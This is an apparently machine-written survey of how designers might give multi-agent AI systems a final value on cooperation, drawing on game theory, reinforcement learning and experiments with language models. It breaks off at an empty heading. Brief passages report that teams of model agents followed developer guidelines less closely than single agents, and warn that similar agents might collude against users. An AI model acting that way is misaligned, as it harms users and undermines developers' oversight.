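# Specifying objectives for AI agents that value cooperation for its own sake

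## Games, rewards and the designer's problem

When several AI agents learn and act in a shared environment, a designer can often obtain cooperation by making it benefit the agents, for example by having the same agents meet repeatedly so that each has something to lose. Some designers also want cooperation to have final value for the agents, meaning that the agents pursue it for its own sake and keep to it even when it leaves them worse off. That aim is hard to specify in a form a machine can pursue, and attempts to do so draw on game theory, moral philosophy, behavioural economics and machine learning.

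*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. In one example, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind. The driver would let the others pass if they could promise not to take the space, but the others may have no way to make that promise binding. The drivers have mixed motives because they all want the traffic to move, but more than one may want the space.

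### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory describes such situations by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the game these payoffs, with the row player's first:

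| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The column player faces the same payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation would fall from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because in every other cell at least one player is cooperating and would gain 1 by defecting. Yet both players would prefer the top left cell, so moving there from mutual defection would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse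 off. A social dilemma is a game with this structure, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

The same payoffs apply when players randomize. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff over the four cells is 1 + 3q − p. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. The two payoffs add up to 2 + 2p + 2q, so any increase in cooperation by either player raises the total.

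### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe the version with several agents, known as a Markov game. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own reward function. Learning becomes harder because each agent's environment includes other agents whose behaviour changes as they learn.

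McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a Markov game called Cleanup. Five agents share a grid with an orchard and a river, and each earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and eventually stop growing. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so in the short run each does best by picking apples while another cleans. Agents can also fire a beam that subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's. Populations of agents trained only on their individual rewards learned to stop firing at one another but not to keep the river clean, and their average collective return ended slightly below zero.

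A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is about the simplest Markov game. It has one state, so a policy is just one number, the probability p of cooperating. Gradient ascent, a common learning method, repeatedly changes the policy in the direction that most improves the agent's payoff. By the formula above, raising p always lowers the agent's own payoff, whatever the value of q, so the agent keeps lowering p. Two agents that start at 0.9 and move by 0.1 at a time each begin with an expected payoff of 2.8. After nine steps both always defect and each gets 1, although every step improved the agent's payoff against the other's policy at the time. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, report a more general result from earlier theory: when agents learn only a probability of cooperating, certain gradient methods either lead both to always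 defect or bring their average payoffs to the level of mutual defection.

Not every learner settles into mutual defection. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two such agents with no memory of past rounds can fall into long spells of cooperation because of an error in their estimates. While both cooperate, each agent's estimate for cooperation reflects a partner who also cooperates. Occasional defections look profitable, so eventually one agent switches to defecting and the other soon follows. Their estimates for defection then drop quickly towards the value of mutual defection. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, because they now seldom cooperate, so cooperation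 soon looks better again and both return to it.

One setting of the game that Banchio and Mantegazza study is the Prisoner's Dilemma above on a different scale. In their simplified model, where both agents start with identical estimates, the formula for that setting implies that agents always end in defection if their exploration rate is above about 0.42. At a rate of 0.1, agents with favourable starting estimates favour cooperation about 97 percent of the time. A designer should not rely on this cooperation, because an improvement in learning can remove it. The cycles vanish when the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. Agents with memory can also cooperate in other ways, which the theory of repeated games covers. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) shows that Q-learners that remember the previous round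 can spend most of their time on cooperative strategies.

### What the task pays and what the agent pursues

So far each agent has pursued exactly what its environment rewards. People often do not. The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut called the payoffs set by the rules of a situation the given matrix. Each person transforms it according to how they feel about outcomes for themselves and for others, and then acts on the result, called the effective matrix. McKee and colleagues apply the idea to machines. The environment supplies a reward, which is the agent's material payoff from the task before anyone adds a value on cooperation. The agent's objective is to maximize a utility, which the designer may compute from that reward in any way. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward and the utility are identical.

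The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the transformation can change. If the row player's objective is the column player's material payoff, its effective matrix has 3 and 4 in the cooperate row and 0 and 1 in the defect row, so cooperation is dominant. A competitive row player, whose objective is its own payoff minus the other's, gets 0 and −4 for cooperating and 4 and 0 for defecting. It gains 4 by defecting in either column, compared with 1 in the given matrix. The given matrix is the same in both cases, and an altruist that meets a defector still receives a material payoff of 0. Distinguishing the two matrices lets us describe an agent whose objective favours cooperation in every column even though defecting would give it a higher material payoff.

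Experimenters can use the same separation. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes a software platform for training agents whose interests partly conflict. The platform holds each agent's private payoff fixed and varies the reward used in training, so that any change in behaviour comes from the reward and not from the task. That reward includes a weight between 0 and 1 that the agent places on another agent's payoff. These weights represent the structure of a relationship, such as the joint venture between Samsung and Sony to make LCD panels, rather than the agents' preferences. The same formula can therefore describe either an agent that cares about its partner or one that only has a stake in its partner's success.

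Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given and work out what follows. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people who build AI systems cannot do this. They have to specify what each agent maximizes, to some extent how it forms beliefs, and even what counts as a single agent, which is not obvious for a fleet of cars that share software and data. The rules of chess or poker define success, but outside such games an objective that seems natural can have bad effects. A classifier that maximizes its share of correct answers may discriminate against a subgroup, and a social media feed that maximizes positive reactions may polarize its readers. Buyers' expectations about whose interests a product puts first also limit the designer's choice.

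### Nearly aligned agents and a bad result

Even a designer who knows what a good joint result looks like can't ensure it by giving every agent an objective close to that result. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a game known as the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents together provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the overall quality is the lower of the two levels. The designer cares only about this overall quality. Each agent's objective is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that picked the lower level, 2 for each if they picked the same level, and 0 for the agent that picked the higher one.

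Suppose both agents start at 7. Overall quality is 7 and each agent scores 9. If one drops to 6, overall quality falls to 6, the agent that dropped scores 10, and the other scores 6. The other agent can then raise its score to 8 by matching the drop, or to 9 by going down to 5. Against an agent at any level k above 0, an agent scores k + 2 by matching it and k + 3 by going one level lower, so the descent stops only at 0, the lowest level. Both agents at 0 is the only equilibrium, with a score of 2 for each and the worst possible service for the designer. Each step down is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If 7 is cooperation and 6 is defection, each agent scores 9 when both cooperate and 8 when both defect. When only one defects, it scores 10 and the other scores 6.

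A bonus of 4 is large on a scale that ends at 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels brings the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. Undercutting a partner at the same level gains an agent half the bonus and loses it one level of quality, so it benefits the agent whenever the bonus is worth more than two levels. On a scale from 0 to 700, a bonus of 4 is less than 1 percent of the range and still leads both agents to 0. With a bonus below 2, both agents at the top level would be an equilibrium. The damage depends on what an agent gains from its next small deviation, so a designer who checks only how closely each objective resembles the intended one can miss it. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, including gradient ascent and Q-learning with random exploration, would converge to the bad equilibrium. The cycles that Banchio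 and Mantegazza found suggest that this claim is too strong for some forms of Q-learning, but they do not give a designer a dependable way to avoid the bad equilibrium.

The example can also be read as a case where each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people and the groups' interests conflict slightly. AI assistants that work for different users are in a similar position. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, warn that in social dilemmas competent agents acting rationally for their principals can produce poor results for the group.

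Agents that behave well alone can behave worse in a team, even when their interests don't conflict. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave language models 12 business tasks in which a commercial goal conflicted with the developer's guidelines, and compared one model working alone with a team of copies in different roles. Overall, the teams did better on the commercial goals but followed the guidelines less closely. For Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point scale of adherence to the guidelines, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded cases where a model refused the task. The transcripts suggested that the division of labour contributed to this gap, because agents worked on narrow parts of the problem and lost sight of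 constraints on the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) adds that when agents keep strictly to their assigned scope, safety goals for the whole system can be neglected, so agents need to know those goals and have the authority to pursue them.

These teams shared a goal and had no bonus for undercutting one another, so the results illustrate the general moral of the Traveler's Dilemma but not its mechanism. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cautions that no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This caveat gives designers limited reassurance, because the agents in the example are only nearly aligned.

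### Where a value on cooperation can go

A designer who wants agents to value cooperation for its own sake can write that value in several places:

- in each agent's payoff, as a welfare weight (the share of its objective that goes to other agents' material payoffs) or as an act-based term (a reward or penalty for the cooperative or uncooperative act itself, whatever follows from it);
- in a context-dependent utility, which ranks the same material outcome differently according to the options, the history, or others' behaviour and beliefs;
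- in a constraint on choice, which leaves the agent's utility as it is but rules out some of the acts that would raise it;
- in a joint objective, a single standard for what all the agents do together.

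## Cooperation as a means and as an end

Before choosing among these places, a designer has to decide exactly what the agent should value and how valuing it differs from finding it useful.

### Cooperating and valuing it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing the act that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The everyday meaning of cooperation is broader. Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that people cooperate when they coordinate their activities without undermining anyone's agency, as coercion and exploitation would. On this view they don't need a shared intention, so workers on an assembly line can cooperate with one another and with their boss even if they neither care about the firm's profits nor know what their part contributes to the product.

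Someone who cooperates at work only to earn a wage values cooperation instrumentally, as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the contrast with intrinsic value through a chain of reasons. Someone might say that helping people in need is good because it is good for their needs to be met, and that this is good because it brings pleasure. The chain has to stop at something good for its own sake.

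Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the contrast between final goods (ends) and instrumental goods (means) with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A thing has intrinsic goodness in itself and extrinsic goodness because of its relations with other things. One of Korsgaard's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. People can value such a pan for its own sake, but only if it is useful. An agent could likewise value cooperation for its own sake, but only when the partner cooperates too, or when the job is worth doing.

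Philosophers disagree about whether cooperation is good for its own sake. William Frankena included it in a long list of intrinsic goods, along with love and friendship, while Monroe Beardsley argued that nothing has intrinsic value. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute to specify what an agent values. The designer's reason for making an agent value cooperation for its own sake may also be instrumental. In a well-known thought experiment, a demon threatens to make you suffer unless you value him for his own sake. You would adopt the attitude to avoid suffering, but the attitude itself would not treat him as a means. A company might likewise build agents that value cooperation for its own sake because such agents are more dependable partners.

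A designer who wants an agent to value cooperation for its own sake writes cooperation into the agent's objective, instead of leaving the policy to use it as a way to get more reward.

### Four things an agent might value

An agent that values "cooperation" might value the other's welfare, its own cooperative act, having its cooperation reciprocated, or the joint activity. The Prisoner's Dilemma distinguishes the first three. An altruist that cares only about its partner's material payoff would cooperate and prefer that its partner defect, because the partner then gets 4 instead of 3. An agent that values its own cooperative act is equally satisfied whether its partner cooperates or defects. One that values reciprocation gets what it wants only when both cooperate.

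The payoff table does not record whether the players do anything together. In Cleanup, the game with the orchard and the river, two agents that clean the river at different times each benefit the other without working together. An agent that values joint activity would want them to clean it side by side, even if the river ended up no cleaner.

### Cooperation that pays

Much of the cooperation that game theorists study requires none of these values. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Against such a partner, permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects at once gets 4, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good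 when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 8, while at δ = 0.2 they are worth 3.75 and 4.25. The same calculation applies if δ is the probability that another round follows.

The threat to defect forever is credible because neither player can gain by being the only one to return to cooperation. But always defecting is also an equilibrium for both players, so repetition makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that this kind of cooperation can be brittle. In their model, news of a defection spreads through a social network, so a defector may lose the cooperation of other players as well. As the parameters change gradually, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from all the players to none.

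Two programs can also cooperate in a single encounter if each can read the other's code. The simplest such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Cooperation fails if two designers write even slightly different programs. A more robust program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of them meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain by cooperating, and all the levels above then cooperate too. An opponent that cooperates with probability p faces cooperation with probability 0.01 + 0.99p, so by the formula for the running game its expected payoff is 1.03 + 1.97p, which is highest if it always cooperates.

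Near-copies may be able to cooperate without reading any code. An agent that meets a copy of itself can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, and that it should therefore cooperate, since it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This reasoning is sound under evidential decision theory, which evaluates each act by the outcome the agent should expect if it chooses that act. It fails under causal decision theory because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, so defection is still dominant. Philosophers have argued over the two theories for decades, but under both the agent cares only about its own payoff.

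### Language models with an incentive to cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measured how well such incentives work on language models. They used six models, all older than today's best: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were told to maximize their own points, and made more than 50,000 decisions across a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game.

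The researchers tested four mechanisms against the unmodified games. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but saw each new partner's record, and in one version also the records of that partner's earlier partners. Mediation let players hand their choice to a mediator with a published plan. In the running game, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector had to pay the cooperator 2, each would end up with 2, and cooperation would become dominant. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

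The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not measured |
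| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, and selection increased defection further. Under the three mechanisms where the researchers could measure its effect, selection pushed the population close to full cooperation. In theory, every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in the same strong sense, so the differences in cooperation between them reflect how well these models used them. Under reputation, for example, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

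The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and by strategic stability. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* calls the mechanisms "morality-agnostic" because they do not require agents to value anyone else's welfare. The experiment therefore shows how much cooperation is possible when agents treat it as a means. Because the instructions told the models to pursue points, the experiment does not rule out that they also value cooperation for its own sake.

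In a related experiment on cooperation between near-copies, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 percent, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 percent of the time when similarity was 80 percent, and it never cooperated at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

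Kundu and colleagues model this behaviour by supposing that an agent considering a switch expects its partner to switch too with probability b. In the running game, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation then expects a payoff of 4 − 3b, which is no better than the 3 it gets by staying once b reaches 1/3. An agent that leaves mutual defection expects 3b, which is better than the 1 it gets by staying once b exceeds 1/3. For the payoffs in their experiment the threshold is 1/2, so most of the models needed more similarity than the theory requires.

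In their reasoning, the models again often cited self-interest as a justification and rarely showed concern for the welfare of both players. When the researchers said that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that it was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100 percent. A false score can therefore mislead an agent that cooperates because it believes its partner is similar.

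### Telling the two kinds apart

An agent that cooperates as a means and one that cooperates as an end can behave identically as long as cooperation benefits them. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good for its own sake by asking whether it would still be good if it existed "in absolute isolation". An experimenter can approximate this test by removing the benefits of cooperation one at a time and checking whether the agent still cooperates.

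One way to test whether an agent cooperates only as a means is to announce the last round of a repeated game. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the standard proof that this removes a self-interested agent's incentive to cooperate, for a game in which donors give up some of their own payoff to help others. In the last round, helping brings a donor nothing, so a self-interested donor refuses. In the round before, the donor knows that everyone will refuse next time whatever happens now, so it refuses then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent that still cooperates in the last round seems to value cooperation for some reason other than later payoffs.

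*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) applies this test to 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent through round 9, but never in round 10. Some other models still cooperated most of the time in round 10, which the paper attributes to cooperation working as a "terminal value". Human subjects typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), where two agents choose quantities, an agent raised its quantity only slightly in round 9 and then played its exact best response in the final round. The paper describes this as altruism that fades as the end approaches, but we would also expect this behavior from an agent that was never altruistic.

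Cooperation in the last round may also come from weak reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the smaller models gave the same fixed response whether or not the game had a known end. Defecting in the last round doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, but the agent has to notice that the round is the last. The experimenter also has to announce the end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own earlier version on this point. Its models kept cooperating through round 15, at rates of 0.89 to 0.95, but nobody had told them that the game would stop there.

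A second test is to see whether the agent still cooperates when nobody can find out what it did. An agent that cooperates for the sake of its reputation would then have no reason to do so. This is hard to arrange because payoffs reveal actions. In the running game, a player who receives 0 knows that its partner defected, so the experimenter would have to add random amounts to the payoffs or report only a total over many partners. The agent must also believe that the experimenter is not watching, or that nothing depends on what the experimenter sees.

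A third test gives the agent a partner who cannot retaliate. In a trust game, one player can invest and the other then decides whether to share the proceeds. With the payoffs in *CoopEval*, sharing gives each player 10, while keeping everything gives the second player 20 and the investor 0. If the two never meet again, the investor cannot respond to the second player's choice. An agent that still shares as the second player gives up 10 for some reason other than future gains from this partner.

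An agent that reasons like the models in the similarity experiment could pass all three tests out of self-interest. It would cooperate in a single hidden encounter with a powerless partner if it took its own choice as evidence of the partner's. The experimenter can rule this out by telling the agent that the partner has already cooperated, so that the agent's choice is no longer evidence of the partner's. Repeating the test with a partner who has defected helps identify what the agent values, because an agent that values only reciprocated cooperation will then defect. Random behaviour can also produce false positives. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o sometimes recognized that defection was dominant but randomized anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

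An agent can fail a test and still place some value on cooperation. An agent that values its cooperative act at 0.5 will defect in the last round of the running game, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. Experimenters can vary this loss to find the point at which the agent stops cooperating.

A fourth way to test whether an agent values joint activity is to offer it a task it can do equally well alone or with a partner. Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate*, gave such a task to three-year-old German children and to chimpanzees. Each could pull in a board of food alone, by taking both ends of a rope, or pull in another board with a partner at the other end. According to the Max Planck Society's *Children prefer cooperation* (2011), the researchers designed the task so that neither option had an obvious advantage. Children chose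 to work together 78 percent of the time and chimpanzees 58 percent, which is not significantly different from chance.

The partner received food whichever option the subject chose, so concern for the partner's welfare does not explain the children's choice. Moir (2011) describes a follow-up that ruled out another explanation, that the children disliked seeing a partner get something for nothing. When they never saw the partner receive a reward, they still chose to work together 81 percent of the time. But the children gave up nothing by working together, so even a faint preference could have produced these results. To measure the preference's strength, an experimenter would have to make the joint option offer a smaller reward. An agent that valued joint activity as an end would accept some loss to work with a partner, unlike an agent that valued only the partner's welfare.

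### Whether a designer should want this

The case for giving agents a final value on cooperation rests on situations where incentives fail. Grim trigger stops working if δ falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and many encounters happen only once. Mediators and contracts need someone to run or enforce them, and similarity signals work only if they are honest. An agent that values cooperation enough for its own sake will keep cooperating without any of these. Tewolde doubts that designers can count on this, because not every agent on an open platform will have received the same moral instructions, and an instruction to sacrifice payoff may not survive stronger optimization. This is a good reason to build mechanisms as well, but no mechanism covers every encounter.

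The same persistence causes trouble when cooperation is harmful. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. A regulator can often break up collusion between self-interested agents by making it unprofitable, but this would be less effective against agents that value cooperating with one another for its own sake. Demand for such agents may also be limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Cooperative Agents*, expects that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first.

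Valuing joint activity for its own sake can lead agents to work together when they would do better alone. Suppose two agents can each do a task alone for a payoff of 3, while working together gives each of them 2.5. If both value joint work itself at 1, they will work together and each lose 0.5 per task, with no benefit to anyone else. They will also depend on each other needlessly. If each agent fails independently on 5 percent of tasks and joint work needs both to succeed, the failure rate rises to almost 10 percent. Valuing the other agent's welfare or the cooperative act does not cause this waste when one agent can do the task equally well alone, provided that choosing to work alone does not count as uncooperative.

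A designer could avoid most of the waste by making the value conditional, as with Korsgaard's frying pan, so that the agent values joint work for its own sake only when the work is useful to the group. If the work had to be useful to the agent instead, the agent would stop cooperating whenever cooperation did not benefit it, which is when the designer needs it to value cooperation for its own sake.

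## Giving weight to other agents' payoffs

A designer can make an agent cooperate at its own expense by putting other agents' material payoffs into its objective. With two agents, the designer picks a welfare weight w between 0 and 1, and agent i maximizes

U_i = (1 − w)·r_i + w·r_j

where r_i is its own material payoff and r_j is the other agent's. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1/2 it counts both payoffs equally, and at w = 1 it cares only about the other agent.

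### How large the weight must be

In the running game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 3. Cooperating therefore changes its objective by −(1 − w) + 3w = 4w − 1, which is positive when w is above 1/4. The partner's choice does not appear in this expression, so above 1/4 cooperation is dominant. At w = 0.3 the row player's objective looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
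|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Defect | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Cooperating is better by 0.2 in both columns. Gradient ascent leads two selfish agents to mutual defection, but now every step raises each agent's probability of cooperating.

The threshold depends on the game. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, w has to exceed c/(b + c). If b were 2 instead of 3, the threshold would be 1/3, and the agent in the table would defect. Units matter too, because the formula adds the two agents' payoffs. A designer who recorded an agent's own payoff in dollars and its partner's in cents would in effect multiply the partner's weight by 100.

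An agent's stake in its partner's success is separate from the weight w it gives to the partner's payoff. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a software firm that depends on another company's platform. The firm's own payoff, r_i, already includes whatever it gains from the other company's success, so w measures only the concern that remains.

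### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same threshold as the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. In its model, agents agree to keep a fixed share s of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. With two agents, s equals 1 − w, so the self-interest level of the running game is 3/4. With n agents, s = 1/n gives each agent an equal part of the total, which amounts to one shared team reward.

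Willis and colleagues could not read the threshold off a payoff table in a Markov game, so they estimated it by training agents. Their games included seven-agent versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when more apples remain in the patch, and never grow back once a patch is bare. The researchers first trained selfish agents, starting with one and gradually adding the others. They then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The test was demanding because the agents had to unlearn selfish behavior. The table shows the average total reward around the threshold.

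| Share kept (s) | Weight on own reward relative to each other agent's | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 to 1 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 to 1 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. These shares are far smaller than the running game's 3/4, mainly because each agent divides the rest among six others. An agent that keeps 0.29 counts its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as anyone else's. In the running game the ratio at the threshold is 3, so the two Markov games require only a little more concern for each of the other agents. The estimates are also conservative, because slightly more selfish agents also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when training began with agents that had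 never met others.

In one recorded run of Cleanup, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only once the apples stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples. It still received a share of what the others picked, because the agents actually transferred rewards to each other. A welfare weight could produce the same behaviour, but would leave the cleaner with a material payoff of 0.

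Poor cooperation does not always call for a new objective. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. Reward exchange slightly lowered the agents' total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run if everyone regularly eats green ones. The learning algorithm did not find this strategy unless the researchers added the players one at a time.

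### Guilt and envy

Many people care less about how much others have than about how it compares with what they have themselves. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, model this as inequity aversion. For two players the formula is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i and x_j are the material payoffs. The term with α, often called envy, applies when the player is behind, and the term with β, often called guilt, applies when it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that envy is at least as strong as guilt. In the running game the row player's objective becomes:

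| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

Once β reaches 1/4, the player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator. This is the same threshold as for w, because when the player is ahead the formula reduces to (1 − β)x_i + βx_j. Guilt is therefore a welfare weight that applies only when the player is ahead. When the player is behind, the weight on the other's payoff is −α, so the player prefers the other to get less. Against a defector, a player always prefers to defect, because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields −4α. If both players have β above 1/4, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and each player prefers to cooperate if the other will.

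An inequity-averse player then prefers to cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β), which is 75 percent when α and β are both 0.5. This threshold is always above 50 percent if envy is at least as strong as guilt, so two such agents that start by cooperating half the time will learn to defect. An agent with a welfare weight above 1/4 prefers to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

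If only one player feels enough guilt, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when both move at once. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the order of moves can change this. A selfish player who moves first will cooperate with a guilty partner, because the partner will copy its move, and mutual cooperation gives it 3 while mutual defection gives it 1.

The model also fits much of what people do in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt reviewed experiments in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common fund. In the final round, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing. From bargaining experiments, they estimated that about 40 percent of people feel strong guilt, with β above 0.5. In a typical four-player experiment, contributions last only if all four players feel that much guilt, which would be true of under 3 percent of random groups. But when subjects could pay to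 punish one another, roughly 80 percent contributed everything. Envy explains the difference, since envious contributors will pay to reduce a free rider's lead.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) applied the inequity aversion model to reinforcement learning. Agents in a Markov game earn rewards at different moments, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually counted for less. Five agents played Cleanup and a version of Harvest, and could fine one another in both games.

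Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned policies in which two regularly cleaned the river, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt made little difference, but one envious agent out of five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that picked too many. The fines removed a large part of the reward that the group gained from this protection.

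The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This value of β is not comparable to 1/4, because these agents incur the guilt penalty at every step while they are ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it worked partly by helping agents connect an act with harm that would otherwise appear much later. They describe the guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since cooperation required nearly all agents to have the guilt penalty.

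More recent work is less favourable. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested inequity-averse agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0. The agents failed to cooperate with either the original or rescaled payoffs, which the researchers attribute to the method's need for careful tuning. Tuning is only part of the difficulty, because although a guilt weight above 1/3 would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in this game, mutual defection would remain one at any setting.

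### Reaching the better equilibrium

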